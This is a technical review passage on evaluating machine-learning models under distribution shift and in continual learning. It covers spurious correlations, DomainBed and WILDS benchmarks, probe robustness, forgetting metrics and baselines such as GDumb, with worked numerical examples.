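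A dependable line would let developers estimate accuracy on new data without labelling it. One method measures how often pairs of models agree, which needs no labels, and uses the trend in agreement in place of the trend in accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting performance under shift, including this one, with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods ranked performance well on synthetic corruptions, the usual test in earlier work, but they generally failed on natural shifts. For now, measuring accuracy on a natural shift requires labelled images.

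### Tests that reward shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that helps a model predict the label but doesn't hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them and camels by the sand. In its medical example, a model trained to find collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model could miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient.

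Models that exploit these shortcuts should do well on ordinary tests and badly on shifted ones. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together on many benchmarks because the shortcuts still work under those benchmarks' shifts.

An invented example with cows and camels shows how. Suppose that shape alone identifies the animal 80% of the time in any setting. Let q be the share of images with the usual background for the animal, and let w be the share of images on which a model follows the background instead of the shape. If the two cues err independently, the model's accuracy is

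$$\mathrm{acc}=wq+(1-w)\times0.80=0.80+w(q-0.80).$$

In the ordinary test set, q is 95%, so following the background always helps. Under shift, it helps only while q stays above 80%.

| How often the model follows the background | Ordinary test, q = 95% | Mild shift, q = 85% | Reversed backgrounds, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half the time | 87.5% | 82.5% | 45% |
| Always | 95% | 85% | 10% |

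Under the mild shift, all three models lie on a rising line, and the one that ignores the animal ranks first. A developer using this benchmark to find a robust model would choose the worst one for a farm where camels stand on grass. Reversing the backgrounds makes the line slope downwards and exposes the shortcut. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same research, states a similar condition: the shift must reverse the non-causal correlation or weaken it enough.

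Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that benchmarks meeting these conditions do not have accuracy on the line, the strong correlation across models between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined do have it, so they call those datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They recommend looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break old correlations without anyone designing the test.

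When models' out-of-distribution accuracy is linearly correlated with their ordinary accuracy, the benchmark may not penalise shortcuts. But the absence of this correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good without some account of which shortcut the shift breaks. Wrong labels can also destroy the correlation, as Sanyal and colleagues found, and so can a test set that is too small.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on what it is for. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark with planted spurious correlations, had already pointed out that DomainBed concerns new domains in general. Only one of DomainBed's seven datasets, ColoredMNIST, has an explicit spurious correlation, between the colour of a handwritten digit and its label. Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS shifts because they occur in practice. If a hospital's new patients differ from its old ones in the same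 way as in WILDS, the model with the highest WILDS score is a sensible choice there, whatever features it uses. Salaudeen and colleagues seem right on the narrower point that a high score on such a benchmark is no evidence that a model ignores shortcuts.

Even when shifted accuracy rises in a clear line with ordinary accuracy, a benchmark may contain images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets where higher ordinary accuracy predicts lower shifted accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the shifted test images. Average accuracy can easily hide such a subset. Suppose it contains 55% of the images, and one model scores 60% both on it and on the rest. A model with higher ordinary accuracy could score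 only 55% on the subset but 80% on the rest, and its overall shifted accuracy would still be higher, at about 66%.

A search for images that good models get wrong could turn up images that are just difficult or mislabelled. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the researchers separated out the most miscalculated examples to avoid confusing difficulty with spurious correlation. They also describe the subsets as semantically coherent, which random labelling errors would not be. The study and the argument it supports have the same lead author, so an independent search would be stronger evidence. Anyone who repeats the search should check that the negative trend also appears in models that were not used to choose the images.

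### Ordinary training as the baseline

Specialised training methods for new domains are designed to make a model rely on features that work in every training domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a well-known example, looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in this literature, pools images from all the training domains and minimises the average loss.

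Before DomainBed, researchers tested domain generalisation methods with different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared an ordinary baseline with the best published results, and the baseline had higher average accuracy even against the best competitor on each dataset. This comparison had the same flaw as earlier ones because the published methods had not used the same networks and tuning. DomainBed's own test was fairer because it ran all fourteen algorithms under equal conditions, and it found no clear advantage for specialised methods. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no algorithm had yet shown a significant improvement over the ordinary baseline.

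Specialised methods can help when a strong shortcut fails completely. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted spurious correlations in medical data and reversed them in the test environment. The specialised methods beat ordinary training significantly only when the planted correlation was so extreme that ordinarily trained models relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they fell far short of a model trained without the planted correlation. A comparison model that had learned from the test environment scored very well by relying entirely on the reversed shortcut. High accuracy after training on the new domain, which Koh and colleagues use as a check on difficulty, therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the right features.

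*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. The problem is easier for specialised methods when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot between domains, as colour does in ColoredMNIST. The shifts in most DomainBed datasets are subtler and involve many features at once. Even on ColoredMNIST, the benefit of these methods depends on the amount of training data. The table gives percent accuracy on the shifted test, averaged over five runs. The last row is for a model given only grey images, so it can't use colour.

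| Training method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.0 | 90.0 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 91.0 |
| Adversarial removal of colour | 74.5 | 91.5 |
| Grey images only | 82.0 | 93.0 |

IRM leads ordinary training by three points with 500 training images and by one point with 2,000. Both leads are about the size of the standard deviation between runs. Going from 500 to 2,000 images raises the accuracy of ordinary training by 21 points, far more than any method does at a fixed training set size, so a comparison of two methods is only meaningful if both use the same training data.

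Papers continue to report methods that beat ordinary training. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains over its baselines of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome, three of DomainBed's datasets. The experiments freeze the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, so that differences between methods come from the training objective. This is a good control, but a gain over ordinary training may disappear when both methods can train the whole network, because ordinary training with a frozen backbone classifies only 37.6% of the PACS sketches correctly. IRM, tested in the same way, was within half a point of ordinary training on all three datasets.

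### Choosing a model with the answers in hand

DomainBed implements three ways to choose a model's settings when the test domain is supposed to be new. Developers can compare settings on images held back from each training domain, on each training domain left out in turn, or on labelled images from the test domain. The third option requires labels that someone facing a new domain may not have, so its results are an upper limit on what careful selection could achieve without them.

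Choosing a method's settings by their accuracy on the test domain can inflate the result by as much as the gains that papers report. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that are equally good on average, but whose accuracy on the test domain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variation is normally distributed, the best of the 20 will score about 1.87 standard deviations, or 3.7 points, above the average. The method would then appear about 3.7 points better than an equally good baseline that the developer ran only once.

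Giving both methods 20 attempts doesn't fully solve the problem. If the new method's results have a standard deviation of 3 points and the baseline's only 2, the new method's best run is expected to score about 5.6 points above its average, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. The new method therefore gains almost two points on the baseline just because its results vary more. Selecting on held-back training images removes this advantage, although both methods may end up with settings that are poor for the new domain.

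For this reason, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* treats the selection rule as part of the method. Testing each trained model on several unseen domains also helps, because if a setting was chosen for scoring well on one domain by chance, chance is unlikely to raise its scores as much on the others.

### When pretraining has covered the new domain

Datasets such as PACS and VLCS are too small to train a large network from scratch, so researchers start with one pretrained on a much larger collection. If that collection came from the web, it probably contains sketches, cartoons and paintings. In that case, holding out the PACS sketches removes sketches only from the final stage of training.

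In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well on shifted test sets mainly because its training data contains similar images. They took LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, removed every image that was more similar to a shifted test image than any image in ImageNet's training set was, and trained CLIP models on the rest. Accuracy fell on some of the shifted test sets but remained high overall, so near-copies of the test images were not enough to explain CLIP's results.

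*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted LAION images into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on one kind at a time. The test sets of renditions were therefore new in style to a model trained only on photographs. Much of CLIP's advantage on renditions disappeared, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that web-scale training had created an illusion of generalization to new domains.

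The two results are compatible. The 2023 experiment removed the training images closest to each test image but left many other drawings and paintings, so the model could still learn what drawings look like. The 2024 experiment prevented this. Together they suggest that CLIP doesn't need to have seen a nearly identical picture, but benefits greatly from having seen the style. This may be what a user wants, since a model that has seen many sketches will be useful for classifying sketches. But classifying images in a familiar style is a different ability from handling a style missing from the training data, and effective robustness on a set such as ImageNet-R doesn't distinguish between them.

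Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether recent progress on DomainBed comes from better methods or stronger pretraining. They found that visual similarity between test images and pretraining data had only a limited effect on the results, and that how well the pretrained model had learned the images mattered more. They measured this by how closely the model's representation of each image matched its representation of the correct class name, and split DomainBed's test images by this measure. Recent methods did very well on images that already matched their labels, but every method struggled with the others.

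Researchers can control for pretraining by starting the new method and the baseline from the same pretrained network. Neither then has a stronger starting point, but both may have seen the test domain during pretraining. If so, the result is weak evidence of how they perform on domains that neither has seen. Reporting separate scores for images that the pretrained network already handles well and those that it doesn't would give clearer evidence.

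### How researchers test probes on language models

Similar problems affect tests of probes, small models that read a language model's internal activations. Some probes predict whether the language model's answer is correct. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on these probes since 2024 and found 13 studies that tested them under distribution shift. No two studies used the same combination of shifted test sets, so their results are hard to compare.

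Of the 13 works, 61% also lacked a strong trained probe as a baseline, and 46% lacked a strong baseline that needs no training. Stacey and colleagues write that 54% tested only one kind of shift, but their table shows six of the 13, or 46%. The remaining seven make up 54%, so they may have swapped the two shares. On either count, about half the works could not show whether a probe that performs well under one kind of shift also performs well under another.

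They then trained more than 2,000 probes under a common set of conditions. Their score, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when one discards the answers that the probe trusts least. Write $A$ for the area under the curve of average quality as the share of discarded answers rises. The score is

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}},$$

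so a perfect ordering scores 1, a random one scores 0 on average, and a worse one is negative. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, averaged over three test sets. The near shift trains the probe on a mixture of other datasets, some of them for the same task. The far shift trains it only on datasets for a different task.

| Method | No shift | Near shift | Far shift |
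|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Probe on the final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Language model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last method has no training data of its own, so its score doesn't change with the shift. It scores lower than the middle-layer probe without a shift and clearly higher under both shifts. Comparing a method with a weak baseline can be misleading. Under the far shift, SATRMD, which measures how far the activations are from those in its training examples, scores 0.35 higher than the final-layer probe. That looks like a large gain in robustness, but SATRMD scores 0.14 lower than the middle-layer probe. Stacey and colleagues note that researchers still commonly use the final layer as a baseline.

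HUQ-SATMD combines a trained probe with the language model's own probability. Its score does not fall under the near shift but falls by more than half under the far shift, so testing only the near shift would miss the drop. Both results come from single training runs. In repeated runs of the middle-layer probe, averaged over three datasets, the standard deviation was 0.05 under the far shift. Small differences between methods are therefore unreliable, but the drop for HUQ-SATMD is much larger than 0.05.

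Long answers need a different baseline. The untrained method, which uses the language model's own probability, does no better than chance on them, so a probe may beat it and still be nearly useless. The middle-layer probe falls from 0.32 to 0.03 on long answers under the near shift.

For these probes, performance without a shift is also a poor guide to performance under one. Across two language models, probes that average activations over the whole answer score 0.58 without a shift, and those that use only the last token (the final word or piece of a word) score 0.57. Under the far shift, the scores are 0.25 and 0.09.

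## Measuring retention when tasks arrive in sequence

An out-of-distribution test runs a finished model on new data. In sequential learning, the model keeps changing as it trains on each task, so the scores have to measure both how well it learns new tasks and how well it still performs earlier ones.

### The accuracy matrix

In the accuracy matrix, $R_{i,j}$ is accuracy on task j after training on task i. For T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute three scores from it:

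$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j},\qquad \mathrm{BWT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\big),\qquad \mathrm{FWT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\big(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\big).$$

ACC is the average accuracy on all tasks at the end of the sequence. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in accuracy on a task between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence. Forward transfer (FWT) is accuracy on a task just before the model trains on it, minus an untrained network's accuracy on that task, $b_j$. Average forgetting is usually backward transfer with the sign reversed.

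Take an invented sequence of three tasks, each a choice between two classes. The table gives percent accuracy.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | 55 | 53 |
| Task 2 | 80 | 94 | 60 |
| Task 3 | 70 | 85 | 93 |

The last row averages 82.7%. Accuracy fell by 25 points on the first task and 9 on the second, so backward transfer, the average change, is −17 points. An untrained network gets 50% by guessing, and forward transfer is the average of the 5- and 10-point gains over that baseline, or 7.5 points.

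Other papers use the same names for different formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malware analysis, averages the change over every later stage instead of only the last, and computes forward transfer without subtracting a baseline. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) averages the entries below the diagonal for backward transfer and those above it for forward transfer. The three versions give very different numbers for the matrix above.

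| Formula | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −17 | 7.5 |
| FreeMOCA | −16.3 | 56 |
| CLEAR | 78.3 | 56 |

Forgetting also has more than one definition. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) counts any improvement on an old task as zero forgetting. If a model loses 10 points on one task and gains 10 on another, its average forgetting is therefore 5 points, whereas the signed formula gives zero. They note that some benchmarks also measure the loss from a task's best score so far rather than from its score just after training.

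The sign of backward transfer flips if the score is an error. In *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) test forecasts of electricity use. They subtract the error just after training from the final error, so forgetting gives a positive value. They write that more negative values mean more forgetting, which contradicts their formula, but they interpret their results correctly.

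### Low forgetting can accompany poor learning

A model can forget less because it learned less, and one that learned nothing would have no forgetting. Suppose a second model learns each of the three tasks to 74% and later loses one point on each of the first two. Its backward transfer is −1, far better than the first model's −17, but its final average is only 73.3%, more than nine points lower. It beats the first model only on the first task, by 73% to 70%.

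Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call the inability to learn new tasks intransigence. One way to measure it is to subtract a model's accuracy on each new task from the accuracy of a network trained on all the data together. If the jointly trained network gets 95% on every task, intransigence is one point for the first model and 21 for the second. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain training on each task in turn had the best intransigence scores. Methods that penalise changes to the network's parameters help preserve accuracy on old tasks but make new ones harder to learn.

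In their rotated-digit experiments, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each of the 20 tasks its own small network, which later training never touched. Backward transfer was therefore zero, but average accuracy was only 56% after one pass through the data and 67% after five. Their method, which stores some old examples and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them, reached 89% after five passes despite losing two points on the earlier tasks.

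### Whether the model knows which task it faces

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) distinguishes three settings by what the model must infer at test time. The difference can be seen in Split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits of MNIST into five tasks: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on.

| Setting | Is the model told the task? | Question on Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Which digit of this known pair? |
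| Domain-incremental | No, and it need not work it out | First or second digit of its pair, that is, even or odd? |
| Class-incremental | No, and it must work it out | Which of the ten digits? |

The problem is much easier when the network is told which task an image comes from. Random guessing gets 50% on a known pair of digits but only 10% on all ten. The developer can also give each task its own part of the network, such as a separate final layer, and switch to the right part at test time. In the class-incremental setting, the network must tell apart digits from different tasks. It learns 1 alongside 0 and 7 alongside 6, so unless it keeps old images, no training step compares a 1 with a 7.

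Getting the digit right in the class-incremental setting requires getting the pair right first, so

$$P(\text{right digit})=P(\text{right pair})\times P(\text{right digit}\mid\text{right pair}).$$

A network that picks the right pair of digits 70% of the time, and then the right digit within that pair 98% of the time, is 68.6% accurate. If it is told the pair, it might score about 98%. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) points out that any sequence of tasks can in theory run in all three settings, so a dataset's name does not show which setting a paper used. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave their network a separate final layer for each group of classes in CIFAR-100, so their scores on that dataset are not comparable with class-incremental scores.

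Forgetting is also harder to interpret when the list of classes grows. After the first task, the network chooses between two digits, and by the end it chooses among ten. Accuracy on images of 1 may fall because the network now mistakes some for 7, even if it still separates 1 from 0 just as well. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that a difference in accuracy counts such confusion as forgetting, and instead tracks changes in the model's confusion on individual examples. A simpler check would be to score the old task again with only its own classes as options.

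Some streams don't fit neatly into any of the three settings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) also lists streams that deliver a single task's examples in batches, and streams with blurred boundaries, where successive tasks share some classes.

### What the benchmark streams contain

The standard image and robot benchmarks differ mainly in what changes from one task to the next.

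| Benchmark | Stream | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Ten digits, two per task | The classes |
| Permuted MNIST | All ten digits in every task, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order each time | The inputs |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 100 classes of small photographs, for example in 20 tasks of five | The classes |
| CORe50 | Short videos of 50 household objects, filmed in 11 sessions | The background and lighting, the objects, or both |
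| CLEAR | Web photographs from about a decade, in date order | The look of the same classes over time |
| Continual World | 10 or 20 tasks for a simulated robot arm | What the arm must do |

Permuted MNIST is the most artificial of these benchmarks. Shuffling the pixels makes the images of one task unrelated to those of the next, so little of what a model learns on one task helps with another, and the benchmark mostly measures how badly tasks interfere. The CIFAR-100 tasks have similar images but different classes, so early tasks can help more with later ones.

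CLEAR has two protocols. The first tests the model on separate images from the same periods as the training data and fills in the whole matrix. The second trains on one period, tests on the next, and then reuses the test images for training. This is closer to how a deployed model receives new data, but it leaves no unseen test images from earlier periods, so it cannot measure forgetting. *The CLEAR Benchmark* reports only accuracy on future periods for this protocol.

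Continual World is a reinforcement-learning benchmark, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The matrix holds success rates instead of accuracies. Forward transfer usually means faster learning here. Let $\mathrm{AUC}_j$ be the agent's average success rate over the whole of its training on task j, and $\mathrm{AUC}^b_j$ that of an agent that trains on task j alone. Forward transfer to the task is

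$$\mathrm{FT}_j=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_j-\mathrm{AUC}^b_j}{1-\mathrm{AUC}^b_j}.$$

If the averages are 0.70 and 0.60, forward transfer is 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. An agent could gain this much even if it failed every attempt before training, so Pan and colleagues warn against confusing forward transfer with success before any training. They also describe early studies that scored agents only on the newest task and so could not detect forgetting.

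Karaouli and colleagues check whether a stream will cause forgetting by dividing a model's error on one dataset after training on another by its error before any training. With a small forecasting network, training on their third synthetic dataset raised the error on the second from 0.33 to 2.86, which is 1.52 times the untrained network's error. The ratio between different electricity datasets was always below 1, and forgetting on them was much milder. The ratio depends on the model, so a stream that causes forgetting in one network may not cause it in another.

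### The stability gap

The accuracy matrix has one row per task, so it omits changes in accuracy during training on each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered before the task ended. They call this drop the stability gap.

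In the three-task example, accuracy on the first task might fall from 95% to 30% soon after the second task starts, then climb back to 80%. The matrix would show only the 95% and the 80%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had already suggested adding rows by testing more often, though they wanted to measure learning speed.

The main experiments of De Lange and colleagues used experience replay, which stores a small share of the old examples and mixes them into later training. One stream, Split-MiniImagenet, has 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks. To measure the worst moments, they take the lowest accuracy on each old task since the model learned it and average over those tasks:

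$$\mathrm{min\text{-}ACC}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\ \min_{n>t_j}A_j(n),$$

where $A_j(n)$ is accuracy on task j after update n, and $t_j$ is the last update of task j's own training. The usual average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, and the average minimum was 0.5%. The final accuracy on the 19 old tasks alone works out at about 31%, so at some point the network had lost almost everything that it later appeared to have kept. The tasks need not all have reached their minimum at the same moment.

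The measured minimum accuracy depends on how often the model is tested. Testing every 1,000 updates gave a minimum of 3.6%, seven times the figure from testing after every update. Testing after every update takes a lot of computation, so De Lange and colleagues used only 1,000 test images per task.

They explain the gap by splitting the gradient into a part that fits the new task and a part that protects the old ones. When a new task begins, the loss on the stored examples is already low, so the protective part is weak and the new task dominates the updates. As performance on the old tasks deteriorates, the loss on the stored examples rises, the protective part grows, and accuracy recovers. The gap was larger when successive tasks were less alike. It appeared in all three settings, including the one where the model is given the task's identity, and with several other kinds of methods for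 reducing forgetting.

A developer who trains a copy of the model offline and releases it after its performance recovers can ignore the gap. For a system that learns while people use it, the minimum performance may matter more than the final average, and De Lange and colleagues point out that an adversary who controls the data stream could trigger a drop on purpose.

### Streams for language models

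TRACE, a benchmark from 2023, trains a language model on eight text tasks in turn. It measures forgetting on those tasks and also tests general ability and instruction following. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports that training on the TRACE tasks eroded general ability and instruction following, and also weakened the models' safety training. It also cites evidence that part of the forgetting in language models is a recoverable loss of how to perform a task, and that the underlying knowledge remains.

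TiC-LM continues a model's pretraining through 114 snapshots of the web in date order, rather than through separate tasks, and tests the model on material from different periods. The accuracy matrix still works if each row represents the latest snapshot the model has trained on and each column represents a test period. A drop in accuracy on an older period is not always a fault, because some facts go out of date. A good model should replace those while keeping the ones that still hold.

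*MLLM-CTBench* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests models that take both images and text. Its seven tasks include mathematics, medicine and questions about art, and have about 70,000 examples between them. A separate model scores the written reasoning from 0 to 100 for logic, use of domain knowledge and, where there is an image, faithfulness to it. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 between human raters.

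LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, had a backward transfer of −15.37 on final answers and −6.54 on reasoning. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often more resilient than answers. The evidence is weaker than it looks because a point of accuracy isn't equivalent to a point on the reasoning scale. With replay, the same model averaged 47.67 on answers and 70.00 on reasoning, so the reasoning scores start higher and may simply move less. The separate scores still help show what a model has lost. In a regression, loss of domain knowledge explained more of the loss of correct answers than any other factor.

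The order of the tasks also affects how much a model forgets. LLaVA lost 17.0 points on the art questions when five other tasks followed them. In the reverse order, only text-based mathematics followed them, and the loss was 24.4 points. Testing one order is therefore not enough to show which tasks a model tends to forget.

The benchmark also compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model's own good answers. The usual reinforcement method penalizes the model for drifting far from an earlier version of itself. The table averages the published answer scores for another small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, over the first six tasks.

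| Training | Just after learning | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 59.3 | 51.9 | −7.4 |
| Reinforcement | 45.2 | 43.0 | −2.2 |
| Reinforcement without the penalty | 57.3 | 44.8 | −12.5 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 59.4 | 56.7 | −2.7 |

The model trained with reinforcement tuning forgot the least but ended with the lowest accuracy, because it had learned much less to begin with. Combining the two methods kept the benefits of both in this experiment, though the combined version used three rounds of reinforcement training per task instead of one.

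The changes in this table differ from the paper's backward transfer scores. Guo and colleagues give a formula that divides by the six earlier tasks, but most of their published averages divide by seven, which makes forgetting look smaller. Their figure for the combined method, −1.20, doesn't match its task scores under either divisor. The combined method appears to forget less than reinforcement tuning alone in the published figures, but it forgets slightly more when the scores are calculated with the formula.

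### Settings in use in 2026

In the classical setting, a model learns during a separate training stage, stores what it learns in its parameters, and updates those parameters using gradients computed on supplied data. Hou and colleagues find that current research departs from all three assumptions. Learning now also happens during pretraining and while a system is in use. The system may store what it learns outside the model, as notes, reusable code or revised instructions, and these updates need no gradients.

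Their catalogue of 14 benchmarks reflects this, although it is a representative selection and was not meant as a full count. Two of the benchmarks cover continued pretraining, five cover further training after pretraining (including TRACE and MLLM-CTBench), six cover learning during use, and one covers both training and use. Five of the six that cover learning during use leave the model's parameters unchanged. SkillFlow, for example, gives an agent 166 tasks in sequence and tests whether it can build, repair and reuse a library of skills. OAKS supplies a stream of facts that may change repeatedly and measures how quickly and reliably the system keeps up.

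These systems can forget without overwriting any parameters. A search of the stored notes may return outdated ones, a long conversation may exceed what the model can read at once, and a skill may stop working when its surroundings change. Hou and colleagues doubt that a single metric can describe all of these failures. An evaluator can still save a copy of the whole system after each task and run every copy on every task, which gives an accuracy matrix. The matrix would show that performance had fallen but not whether the notes, the skills or the model caused it. SEAGym, the benchmark that covers both training and use, partly addresses this by saving snapshots, retesting old tasks and recording costs.

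## Testing whether a model really forgets less

A new method may lose less accuracy on old tasks than the baselines and still have no real advantage. The benchmark may be too easy, the baselines may be weak or badly tuned, or the new method may use more memory or computation. Researchers have found all these problems in published comparisons.

### When the network knows which task it faces

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. On Split MNIST, it looks excellent if the evaluator tells the network which pair of digits an image comes from, and useless otherwise. The table gives percent accuracy for EWC and three other methods that store no examples, using results that Prabhu, Torr and Dokania collected in *GDumb*.

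| Method | Pair known | Pair unknown |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 98.6 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1 | 19.7 |
| Memory-aware synapses | 99.2 | 19.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 24.2 |

A network that remembers only the last pair of digits scores about 20% on all ten. Three of the four methods do no better than this when the network is not told which pair a digit comes from, so they have preserved almost nothing that helps in that setting. When it is told, all four score close to 100% and within a percentage point of each other, so the results cannot show whether one retains more than another.

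A harder dataset doesn't fix the problem by itself. On CIFAR-100, with known tasks and one pass through the data, EWC scored 42.4%, while the base network without any protection against forgetting scored 42.9%. Without that comparison, a reader might credit EWC with all of the 42.4%.

### Retraining from a small store

Prabhu and colleagues designed GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", as a baseline that makes no attempt to learn continually. It stores a balanced sample of the stream. When someone needs predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on that sample alone. If the store holds k examples and the stream has contained C classes so far, each class has a quota of k/C. For each new example, GDumb does the following:

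1. If the class has already filled its quota, ignore the example.
2. Otherwise, if the store has room, add the example.
3. If the store is full, delete a random example from the largest class and add the new one.

With room for 500 images, GDumb stores 250 from each of the first two classes. When a third class arrives, GDumb replaces some of the stored images with new ones until each class has about 167. After ten classes, each has 50. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the network must choose among all ten classes and the other methods see the stream only once.

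| Method | 200 stored images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient episodic memory (GEM) | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| Experience replay | 27.5 | 33.1 | 41.3 |
| Replay of the examples most at risk (MIR) | 29.8 | 40.0 | 47.6 |
| GDumb | 35.0 | 45.8 | 61.3 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a store of 500 is 1% of them. The rival methods had a store of the same size and also trained on the other images, yet they did worse than GDumb, which trained only on its store. The rivals' scores are therefore no evidence that they retained anything useful from the images they discarded. Part of GDumb's lead may come from its strong data augmentation, which the rivals may have lacked.

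A method that leads on one division of a dataset may lose that lead on another. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images, GDumb's average accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 58.8% for iCaRL and 63.8% for BiC, two methods that also store examples. When the network instead started with 50 of the classes and added the rest one at a time, GDumb scored 58.4%, iCaRL 44.2% and BiC 47.1%. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that methods like BiC deteriorate quickly when there are many steps.

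### Equal memory and equal computation

Comparing methods by the number of stored examples can leave out other uses of memory. Some methods keep a copy of the old network, and generative replay trains a second network to imitate old images. One CIFAR-10 comparison in *GDumb* measures the memory for both images and networks in megabytes. Each image has 3,072 one-byte values, so 1,000 images take 3.07 megabytes.

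| Method | Extra memory, megabytes | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0 | 15.0 |
| Generative replay | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Learning without forgetting | 4.38 | 19.2 |
| Experience replay | 3.07 | 41.3 |
| GDumb | 3.07 | 61.3 |

Generative replay stores no real images, but its generator takes up as much memory as about 11,000 of them, so counting only stored examples understates its memory use. Its accuracy is almost the same as that of plain sequential training.

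Methods with equal memory can use different amounts of computation, and GDumb goes through its stored images many times. In the supplement to their paper, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania varied the number of passes over 500 stored CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy rose from 28.4% after 8 passes to 39.9% after 64, 43.9% after 128 and 47.5% after 512. A hundred passes over 500 images process as many images as one pass over all 50,000. With about that much computation, GDumb would score between 40% and 44%, well above experience replay's 33.1% but little or no better than MIR's 40.0%. With only eight passes, it would score below both. This comparison is rough, since the supplement used a different network and replay methods also process stored images.

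GDumb trained in 60 seconds, compared with 250 for EWC, 449 for a faster version of GEM and 5,238 for GEM itself, even though GDumb ran on a slower GPU. Prabhu and colleagues describe it as at least 7.5 times faster than existing efficient methods. That is true of the faster GEM, but GDumb was only about four times faster than EWC. Accuracy was also measured only at the end, so GDumb had to train just once. Getting predictions after each of 20 tasks would require training 20 networks, which could take up to 1,200 seconds.

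### Features that never change

GDumb tests whether a method gains anything from examples it does not store. In *RanDumb*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues test whether training on the stream produces useful features. Their baseline transforms the raw pixels with a random function fixed before any data arrive, then trains a linear classifier on the result. It stores no examples and processes each one only once, yet on many benchmarks it significantly outperformed features that deep networks had learned continually. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), a later version of the study, presents GDumb and RanDumb as complementary.

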